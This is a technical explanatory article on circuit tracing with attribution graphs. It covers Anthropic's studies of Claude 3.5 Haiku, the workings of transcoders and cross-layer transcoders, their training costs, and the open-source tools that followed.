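# Circuit tracing with attribution graphs: Anthropic's studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open-source tools that followed

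## What circuit tracing is for, and the ideas it rests on

Circuit tracing is a method for finding the intermediate steps a language model took to produce a particular word in response to a particular prompt. It produces a graph for that prompt, which runs from the prompt's words through internal units of the model to the word it outputs. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Circuit tracing belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations.

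Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how the model gets this answer. The model might go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin from a similar sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same word, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used. The attribution graph showed both, side by side. No programmer wrote either route into the model. Anthropic's plain-language announcement of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), explains that models learn their own strategies in training, and that these are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word.

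A circuit is the part of a network that does a given job, described as a subgraph of the full computation with components or internal units as nodes and flows of information as edges. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of looking for circuits. Some researchers assemble a dataset that exercises a capability, such as comparing two numbers, and look for the smallest set of components that preserves the model's performance on it. Others take a single query and trace how internal units combine to produce the answer. Circuit tracing takes the second approach, so a graph for the Dallas prompt may not describe how the model handles another prompt. Each graph also explains only one output token, while a long answer can have hundreds.

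### How a transformer gets from a prompt to a token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs one more. This new token is added to the sequence, and the model runs again. Claude, like most current language models, is a transformer. Much of the vocabulary that circuit tracing uses to describe transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

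For every token position the model keeps a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model learned for that token in training. A stack of layers then works on it. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the vector and overwrites nothing. The running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, which goes by the name of normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

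$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ stands for the stream once the attention part has added its share. Write this out for all the layers and the final vector is the embedding plus everything that any layer ever added. The model multiplies that vector by one last matrix and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function turns them into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the last step is a multiplication, a logit is a sum too. It makes sense to ask how much of the score for "Austin" came from a given layer.

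Attention moves information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the word "is", which contains no information about Texas by itself, so attention heads have to bring that information over from "Dallas". Each layer has several heads. A head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each position draws on each earlier one, and copies over a linear transformation of the information at those earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these two operations can be separated. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, everything else the head does is linear. Circuit tracing therefore takes the attention patterns as given, which makes the arithmetic tractable but leaves unexplained why a head attended where it did.

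The MLP part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The numbers in the middle of an MLP are the activations of its neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in the MLPs. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers with the MLPs removed, and reported that they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. Circuit tracing is largely an attempt to supply that missing understanding.

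### Why single neurons looked like the wrong unit

An MLP is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Seeing that such a neuron is active on a prompt reveals very little about the prompt.

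The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features (here, properties of the input) than it has neurons. In a space of $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can represent each feature with one of these nearly perpendicular directions, but activity along one direction then looks like slight activity along others. This interference causes little trouble as long as features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active at the same time.

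In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers added that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

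That caution remains justified. Bricken and colleagues themselves showed that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the mixed neuron. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact, and cited recent work that finds MLP neurons more interpretable than earlier work had suggested.

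Circuit tracing needs units that are active on few inputs and that a person can usually name. This is true whether or not superposition is what made the neurons hard to name, so the dispute has limited bearing on the method.

### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

The first widely used tool for finding such units was the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that takes a vector $x$ of activations from inside the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds $x$ from that list:

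$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and each $f_i(x)$ is how strongly unit $i$ is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so the autoencoder uses only a few units at a time. These learned units are also called features, which is the sense used in circuit tracing. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of MLP activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and looked most closely at a run that gave 4,096 features. Typical features were far easier to interpret than the neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) pursued the same idea in parallel.

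An autoencoder gives a better description of a state the model has already reached, but it doesn't show how the model got there. Suppose one autoencoder describes the residual stream before an MLP and another describes the MLP's output. To learn how a feature in the first affects a feature in the second, a researcher still has to trace the effect through the MLP, where each feature is usually a blend of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

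*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the problem with tracing features through an MLP. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates a feature after it. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some prompts where the Polish feature is active. One can estimate the effect on a given prompt from the gradient, but the gradient through the MLP changes with the input, so the estimate holds only for that prompt.

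They proposed to replace the MLP. A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder and a different training target: it receives the MLP's input and has to reproduce the MLP's output. With $z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$ for the feature activations, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the output is $\mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$, and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1.$$

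The second term is the penalty on activity. Each feature now has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Because the stream is a plain sum, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right),$$

with $d_i$ the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ the encoder vector of the later one. Only $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. The dot product is a fixed property of the trained transcoders, so the surname questions have an answer that doesn't require trying every surname. If the contribution passes through an attention head, the head's attention weight comes in as a further factor, and Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as fixed.

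They used this to build graphs for single prompts. The procedure starts at one feature, computes how much each earlier feature contributes to it, keeps the largest contributors, repeats this for each of them, and merges the resulting paths. They tested it on a feature of GPT2-small, a small, old language model, without first looking at any text on which the feature was active. The graph led back to semicolons, years, an opening bracket and surnames. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and when they then checked the text, it confirmed the guess.

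Replacing autoencoders with transcoders apparently loses little. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. On three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions as well as autoencoders or better for a given number of active features, though the team had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which somewhat favors them. The team also tested transcoders on prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a later year. A handful of transcoder features in one layer recovered most of the model's performance. They did better than the same number of neurons until the researchers added the 24th feature, which raised the scores of all years about equally and made performance fall sharply.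 Because a transcoder is a trained approximation, it can contain parts that hurt its performance. It can also reach the right output by steps that the original MLP does not use, since the training target does not rule that out.

Dunefsky and colleagues credit the idea of a transcoder to two earlier proposals that nobody had followed up. They thank Joshua Batson of Anthropic for the conversation that prompted their work. Batson is the corresponding author on both of Anthropic's 2025 papers.

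### The two papers and the tools

Anthropic published both papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and evaluates it, mostly on 18L, an 18-layer research model that had only been pretrained. Lindsey and colleagues apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, in a series of case studies. They chose successful cases to present, and roughly estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

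Ameisen and colleagues say the core logic of their graphs is essentially that of Dunefsky and colleagues, but they changed the transcoder so that one feature can write to many layers, which removes a lot of repetition from the graphs. They also showed the transcoder's errors in the graph, pruned by considering the whole graph instead of working greedily step by step as the earlier procedure did, and built an interface for reading the graphs.

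Claude's weights are private, so nobody outside Anthropic could use these methods on it. On 29 May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for models with public weights. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it during the company's fellowship programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and explore graphs. The first examples used Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, small models from Google and Meta.

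The work on any model goes through the same steps, here with the Dallas prompt as the example.

1. Train the stand-in. This happens once per model and is the expensive part. Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting it in place of the MLPs gives the replacement model.
2. Compute the graph for one prompt. The researchers run the original model on the Dallas sentence, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, in the form of error nodes. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's output exactly on this sentence. The attribution graph records the direct linear effect of each token, active feature and error node on the later features and on the logits.
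3. Prune it. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the nodes and edges that contribute little to "Austin".
4. Label what remains. A researcher reads samples of text on which each surviving feature is active, gives it a name, and groups features that play the same role into supernodes such as "Texas" or "say a capital".
5. Test the result on the original model. The graph describes the stand-in, so for Claude itself it is only a hypothesis. The researchers suppress or boost a supernode inside Claude and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before they looked at the outcome of these interventions.

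## Training the replacement model

Like the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) learns from the inputs and outputs of the original model's MLPs, but it covers all layers at once. The researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record each MLP's input and output vectors for every token. The original model's weights stay fixed.

### Features that write to many layers

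Every layer of the CLT has its own features and its own encoder. With $h'_\ell$ for the MLP's input at layer $\ell$, as before, the features of that layer have the activations

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, h'_\ell\right).$$

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can start in the same way, and the difference lies in the decoder. A PLT feature writes only to the layer it reads from. A CLT feature has one decoder vector for that layer and another for each later layer, so the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over the features of all layers up to $\ell$:

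$$\hat m_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\, z_k.$$

In a CLT with 17 layers, a feature that reads at layer 3 has 15 decoder vectors, which can point in different directions. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features mainly help reconstruct one or a few layers, while others have strong outputs through the last layer. Most features are in between.

The extra decoders in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) let one feature write to several layers. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller share of it unless later layers write it again. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) needs a new copy of the feature at each of those later layers, while a CLT can often represent them all with one feature, which shortens the paths in the graph.

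JumpReLU is a function with a threshold $\theta$ that training sets separately for each feature:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary ReLU has its threshold at zero, so keeping a feature off when the input matches it only weakly requires subtracting a constant, which also lowers the activation when the match is strong. JumpReLU sets the activation to zero for weak matches and leaves it unchanged for strong ones.

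The jump has no useful slope for training the threshold $\theta$. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss, and a tiny change in $\theta$ almost never affects the loss. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which contains the training recipe that the CLT work builds on, uses an artificial slope for inputs in a band around the threshold, so tokens on which a feature is close to switching on or off can move its threshold.

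### What the loss rewards

Training minimises the sum of two terms, where $m_\ell$ is the true MLP output and $i$ runs over the features of a layer:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat m_\ell - m_\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\, z_{\ell,i}\right).$$

The first is the reconstruction error, which covers every layer, so a CLT that got the model's final output right but missed the intermediate ones would score badly. Ameisen and colleagues hope this makes it harder for the CLT to learn a different mechanism from the original model's, though they say it is no guarantee.

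The second term keeps the features sparse. The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues, like the first sparse autoencoders, used a penalty that grew in proportion to activity. Because weaker activations reduce that penalty, training makes them too small, a fault that researchers call shrinkage. The tanh function rises in a nearly straight line close to zero and then levels off at 1. With $c = 4$, the value in Anthropic's recipe, a feature whose activation times decoder length is 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.96, and from 1 upwards it adds practically 1. Strong and moderate activity therefore receive about the same penalty, and the sum is close to the number of active features.

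Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported that autoencoders trained with this penalty gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, often by a wide margin, but were much harder to interpret. They had many more features that were active very often, some on over 10 per cent of inputs, and the team put the idea aside. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues combined the penalty with JumpReLU. They found that this pair modestly outperformed the alternatives, though they suspect that other choices could do about as well.

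The factor $\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder vectors end to end. Without it, training could lower the penalty without changing the output by halving every activation and doubling the decoder vectors. In a CLT, the factor also affects how features spread across layers. A feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers has a joined vector only three times as long as that of a feature that writes to one, and the tanh reduces even this difference. One feature that writes to nine layers therefore incurs a much smaller penalty than nine features that write to one layer each, so training favours merging them. The designers intended this, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty can also lead a CLT to replace a chain of steps with a set of one-step shortcuts.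 Jakob Hansen, who trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, tried summing the decoder lengths across layers instead. This made little difference to how the active features spread over the layers, and it made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set.

Penalising activity makes some features stop activating on any input, and these dead features waste capacity. Anthropic's recipe starts with roughly 10,000 features active on each input and raises $\lambda$ linearly from zero over the whole run, so that features become selective gradually. It also adds a third, very small loss term that pushes inactive features back towards their thresholds. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode warn that this third term can make a run look better than it is, because it keeps features in use that contribute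 nothing meaningful.

### How large a CLT is

The extra decoders add up quickly. Say that each of $L$ layers has $N$ features and that the residual stream has $d$ dimensions. A full set of PLTs needs $LNd$ numbers for its encoders and the same again for its decoders. The CLT's encoders are no bigger, but its first-layer features write to $L$ layers, its second-layer features to $L-1$, and so on down to one. The decoders therefore contain

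$$\left(L + (L-1) + \dots + 1\right)Nd = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,Nd$$

numbers, which is $(L+1)/2$ times as many as in the PLTs. The research model 18L has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17. A CLT for it has 9 times the decoder parameters of equally wide PLTs and, with the encoders included, $(1+9)/(1+1) = 5$ times the total. For a deeper model the ratio is worse.

### Data and hardware

Ameisen and colleagues save the recorded activations to a distributed file system and load them during training. Recording every layer takes no more computation than recording one, since the model has to run anyway, but the amount of data to move grows in proportion to the number of layers. The volume is hard to manage even for small models such as Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions. Two vectors per layer, at two bytes per number, take about 131 kilobytes per token, so a billion tokens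 take up the 130 terabytes or more that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report.

The training text for 18L was pretraining data only. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues mixed in finetuning data.

They also shuffle the data token by token, so that each batch contains tokens from many unrelated documents instead of a few long passages. Their results were significantly worse without this step. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained without any shuffling, however, training was less stable but the final transcoders were hardly worse. They suggest that large batches make shuffling less important. This matters in practice because shuffling is one of the main reasons to store activations. EleutherAI's training library doesn't shuffle or store activations, and computes them as it needs them.

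A large CLT doesn't fit on one accelerator (a GPU or similar chip), so Anthropic shards it across several, giving each a share of the features with their encoders and decoders. For each batch, every accelerator receives the activations and computes what its own features contribute to the reconstruction. An all-reduce operation then adds up these partial reconstructions and returns the sum to every accelerator. Each accelerator uses the sum to calculate gradients and update its own features.

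The all-reduce step moves more data when training a CLT than when training a PLT. In Anthropic's setup, parameters take up the same fraction of each accelerator's memory in both cases, so each accelerator holds the same number of parameters. It also performs the same number of operations, because the arithmetic is proportional to parameters times batch size. A CLT with the same number of features as a PLT therefore needs more accelerators, but not more work from each. However, the accelerators that train a PLT for one layer add up reconstructions of only that layer's output, while those that train a CLT add up reconstructions of every layer's output. For 18L that is 17 times as many numbers per token, so the network between the chips needs 17 times the bandwidth. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time on the network code.

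Ameisen and colleagues proposed two improvements that they did not build. The first is to use sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that fetch only the decoder vectors of active features. In the largest CLT for 18L, about 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token, yet an ordinary matrix multiplication goes through all 10 million. The encoder would still have to run in full, since nobody knows in advance which features will be active, but most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders. They estimated that sparse kernels could reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. A sparse kernel would also omit the gradients that JumpReLU's artificial slope gives to some inactive features. They thought it plausible that this wouldn't matter, but had not tried it.

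The second would eliminate the all-reduce. The encoder stays split across accelerators by feature, but each accelerator takes one slice of the output dimensions and holds every feature's decoder entries for that slice. It can then compute the full reconstruction error for its slice without summing partial results across accelerators. The accelerators still have to share which features are active and how strongly, but so few are active that this requires sending little data.

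By August 2025, Google DeepMind had written a sparse decoder for its own software, and EleutherAI had combined sparse kernels with a decoder divided by output dimension. EleutherAI's version uses an activation function called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the size of each message between GPUs is known beforehand. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that this arrangement reached 47.8 per cent of the hardware's theoretical speed in a test on four GPUs, compared with 40 per cent when the decoder was divided by features. The gain is modest on one machine, where the connections between chips are fast. The researchers expect the usual approach, dividing by features, to lose the most speed when the network between machines is slow.

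### How closely the stand-in matches

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features for 18L and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The largest 18L run used about 3 billion tokens. Its normalised reconstruction error, roughly the share of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce, was about 11.5 per cent, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest Haiku run used about 16 billion tokens, and its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7 per cent, even though it had three times as many features and an average of 235 active per token. On both models, larger CLTs had lower error, and their features scored higher on automated measures of interpretability. Allowing more active features would have lowered the error further, but the team aimed for the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs.

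Low reconstruction error at each layer doesn't ensure that the whole replacement model behaves like the original. In training, the CLT received only the original model's residual stream. Once it replaces all the MLPs, its errors at earlier layers alter the stream it receives at later layers, and the errors compound.

To see how much this matters, Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model's most likely next token with that of 18L. With the largest CLT, the two models agreed 50 per cent of the time. The test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. The figure doesn't carry over to Haiku, where the CLT's reconstruction error is much larger. A replacement model that picks a different token half the time can't be used to explain why the original picked the one it did, so the researchers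 correct its errors before they compute a graph.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a similar result on another small model, GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens, using a plain ReLU. With 79 features active, it matched GPT-2 Small on 59 per cent of tokens. This is a useful check that the architecture works outside Anthropic, but the two percentages are hard to compare because the score depends heavily on how many easy tokens the test includes.

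Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried training per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 on the model's final output as well as on its layers. This brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the features accounted for slightly less of the attribution graphs, so the researchers dropped the idea.

### What it costs, and whether PLTs are the better buy

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train a CLT for two of Google's open-weight Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, running at half its theoretical speed. For the 9-billion-parameter model, training a CLT with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 3,844 hours.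 On a machine with eight H100s, training would take roughly a day for the smaller model and 20 days for the larger.

Training takes 18 times as much compute for a model four and a half times the size because several increases multiply. The larger model's CLT has 2.5 times as many features and trains on three times as many tokens, which together account for a factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of about 2.4 comes from the larger model being wider and deeper. Each additional layer gives every earlier feature in a CLT one more layer to write to.

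This makes comparing CLTs with PLTs at equal training compute more informative than comparing them at equal numbers of features, where CLTs did better on every metric that Ameisen and colleagues used. At equal training compute, they found CLTs better on some metrics and about equal on others, even without sparse kernels. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but CLTs need far fewer features to reach a given level of performance.

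Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GPT-2, with 32,768 features per layer in the CLTs and 131,072 in the PLTs, which gives the two roughly the same number of parameters. The CLTs generally performed better, both on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B. But the PLTs were "not dramatically worse", and a group with little memory can train them one layer at a time, whereas a CLT has to be held in memory all at once.

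The same researchers also tested designs between the PLT and the CLT. One was a PLT with a skip connection, an additional linear path from the MLP's input to its output that carries no sparsity penalty. It lowered the reconstruction error but didn't produce better graphs on GPT-2, perhaps because the linear path also passes on errors from earlier layers. On Llama-3.2-1B it helped somewhat. Another was an "incremental" CLT, in which all the features that write to a layer share that layer's decoder weights. It did about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and adding a skip connection made it about as good as a CLT. These results suggest that the full CLT is a good choice for groups with the resources to train one, and that other groups can still trace circuits with some loss of quality. Ameisen and colleagues largely agree, and expect that even graphs made of raw neurons would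 yield insights.

### CLT-Forge and the outside groups

Anthropic described its training method but did not release its training code. The open-source libraries that followed each covered part of the work. Some could train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for models about the size of GPT-2, because they put a full copy of the CLT on every GPU. EleutherAI's library could handle larger models, but it focused on the TopK activation function and did not store the model's activations, so it had to recompute them on every pass through the data. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combined sharded training, stored activations, automatic feature labelling and a visual interface in one library, and used circuit-tracer to compute the graphs.

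Their main demonstration is a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features at each of its 16 layers. By the formula above, the decoders alone have $136 \times 65{,}536 \times 2{,}048$ parameters, about 18 billion, and the encoders bring the total to about 20 billion. Llama-3.2-1B itself has roughly one billion. The CLT's weights take up about 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that, without further tricks, training became unstable if these were stored in less than four bytes each. At four bytes each, the averages add about 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of an H100, not counting activations. Dividing the features among eight H100s made the run possible, and it took 17 hours and 35 minutes, or about 140 GPU-hours.

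CLT-Forge also switches to a sparse decoder when few enough features are active for that to be faster, which is about 100 for a dictionary of this width. The Llama run reached that point a third of the way through. The library also compresses the stored activations by rounding each number to one byte. Draye and colleagues report that this shrinks the data by up to 3.6 times, though their figures for the Llama run, around 4 terabytes instead of roughly 20, imply a reduction of about five times. They measured a 12.5 per cent error in the activations from the rounding. That is a large error for data that the CLT is supposed to match closely, so a group with enough disk space might prefer not to compress the activations.

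The following table compares these runs with those of Ameisen and colleagues. For the two CLT-Forge runs, the error is the share of variance left unexplained, which is close to Anthropic's measure but may not be identical to it.

| Model | Features in total | Training tokens | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | about 3 billion | 88 | 11.5% |
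| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 235 | 21.7% |
| GPT-2 (CLT-Forge) | 295,000 | 209 million | 10 | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (CLT-Forge) | 1.05 million | 307 million | 22.5 | 25.4% |

The CLT-Forge runs are far smaller and allow far fewer active features, so an error of about a quarter is respectable. Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to train CLTs on a model with a billion parameters. That claim seems too strong, because Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published results for CLTs on the same Llama model in 2025, when EleutherAI's code was already public. CLT-Forge adds a documented process for going from raw text to a finished graph on one machine that many university groups can rent. Draye and colleagues still list training cost and memory use among the method's main limits.

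### Who can do this work

Transcoders for a given model need to be trained only once, so one group can pay for training that many others use. Google DeepMind has done this on the largest scale. Its *Gemma Scope 2* suite (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders and skip-transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists a folder for CLTs. Hansen's CLTs for Qwen 3 are also free to download and work with circuit-tracer. Researchers who want to study some other model have to train a new transcoder first, which takes weeks on a machine with eight H100s even for a model of 9 billion parameters.

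Training a CLT for a production model costs far more. Ameisen and colleagues give no compute figure for Haiku, and its size is not public, but their estimate for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma allows a rough calculation. The Haiku run had six times the features and a little over five times the tokens of the run in that estimate. If Haiku were as wide and as deep as that Gemma model, its CLT would have taken about 120,000 H100 hours. A large AI company can easily afford this, but few academic groups could. Training also requires the activations of every layer, which only someone with the model's weights can record.

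## Computing and pruning the graph for one prompt

Computing a single graph is quick once the transcoder is trained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether language models plan ahead, reports times of a few seconds for a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Most of the work comes before and after, when researchers have to make the replacement model match the original on the prompt and then reduce a graph with up to millions of edges to one that a person can read.

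### The local replacement model

The local replacement model corrects the replacement model's accumulated errors on a single prompt. To build it, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers it used for normalisation. They then replace the MLPs with the CLT's features and use the recorded values to remove every remaining difference.

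They hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values. Before a layer uses the stream, the model divides the stream's vector by a denominator that measures the vector's size. If one feature wrote more to the stream, the denominator would grow and all the other features' contributions would shrink slightly. Fixing the denominator removes this side effect.

What remains is the part of each MLP's output that the CLT failed to reproduce. With $m_\ell$ for the true output at layer $\ell$ and $\hat m_\ell$ for the CLT's reconstruction, the error at each token position is

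$$\varepsilon_\ell = m_\ell - \hat m_\ell.$$

The local replacement model adds this vector back at the layer and position where it arose. The sum $\hat m_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell$ is the true MLP output, so the residual stream at every layer and the logits are the same as in the original model.

This exact match isn't evidence that the CLT is good, because even a CLT with no active features would produce it. The error vectors would then contain the MLPs' entire output. The match also doesn't show that the features interact the way the original model's components do. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point, stays close to it nearby and can be far off elsewhere. Here the point is the prompt, and changing the model's activity moves away from that point.

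### Why effects between features are linear

Every operation between one feature and another in a later layer is linear. The earlier feature adds its decoder vectors to the residual stream, which carries them forward unchanged. Attention heads may also copy them to other positions, using fixed weights and a fixed linear transformation. The model then divides by a fixed number and takes the dot product of the result with the later feature's encoder vector. The MLPs would have introduced a nonlinearity, but the transcoder has replaced them.

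The only nonlinear operation left is the JumpReLU inside each feature, which sets weak activations to zero. The JumpReLU's input, the feature's pre-activation, is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. Doubling an earlier feature's output would double its direct contribution and leave the others unchanged.

Freezing the nonlinearities makes the measured effects exact, which they weren't in earlier work on circuits made of sparse features. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes two older approaches. Some researchers switched off the active features one at a time and recorded how the model's performance changed, which takes a separate run of the model for every feature. Others estimated the effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate, because a gradient gives only the slope at the current point and the function may curve. With the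 nonlinearities frozen, the function is linear and has the same slope everywhere, so the gradient gives the exact effect.

An undated blog post, *One Nonlinearity Left*, reports a numerical check of this on a toy model with eight layers, 96 features per layer and no attention. Every pre-activation equalled the sum of its incoming contributions to within rounding error (about $10^{-15}$). The author then suppressed one feature in the first layer and compared the graph's predicted changes with the actual ones. One layer later the two were almost perfectly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but six layers later the similarity had fallen to 0.48. It fell mainly because roughly 20 of the 96 features in each layer had crossed their thresholds and switched on or off, which a linear sum can't represent. Freezing the normalisation contributed little. The toy result is weak evidence about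 the size of the problem in Claude, but the mechanism is general. The sums are exact for the activity the model had on the prompt, and become less reliable as someone changes that activity.

### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node.

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt.
- A feature node stands for one active feature at one token position. A feature that is active on three tokens has three nodes.
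- An error node stands for the error vector at one layer and one position.
- An output node stands for a candidate next token, and its value is that token's logit.

The largest CLT for 18L averages 88 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt would give about 880 feature nodes. It would also give 170 error nodes, one for each of 17 layers at each position. There are usually only a few output nodes. The circuit-tracer library, for example, takes the most likely tokens until they make up 95 per cent of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

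Edges start at embedding, feature and error nodes and end at feature and output nodes. Embedding nodes have no incoming edges because the prompt is given, and error nodes have none because nobody knows what produced the error.

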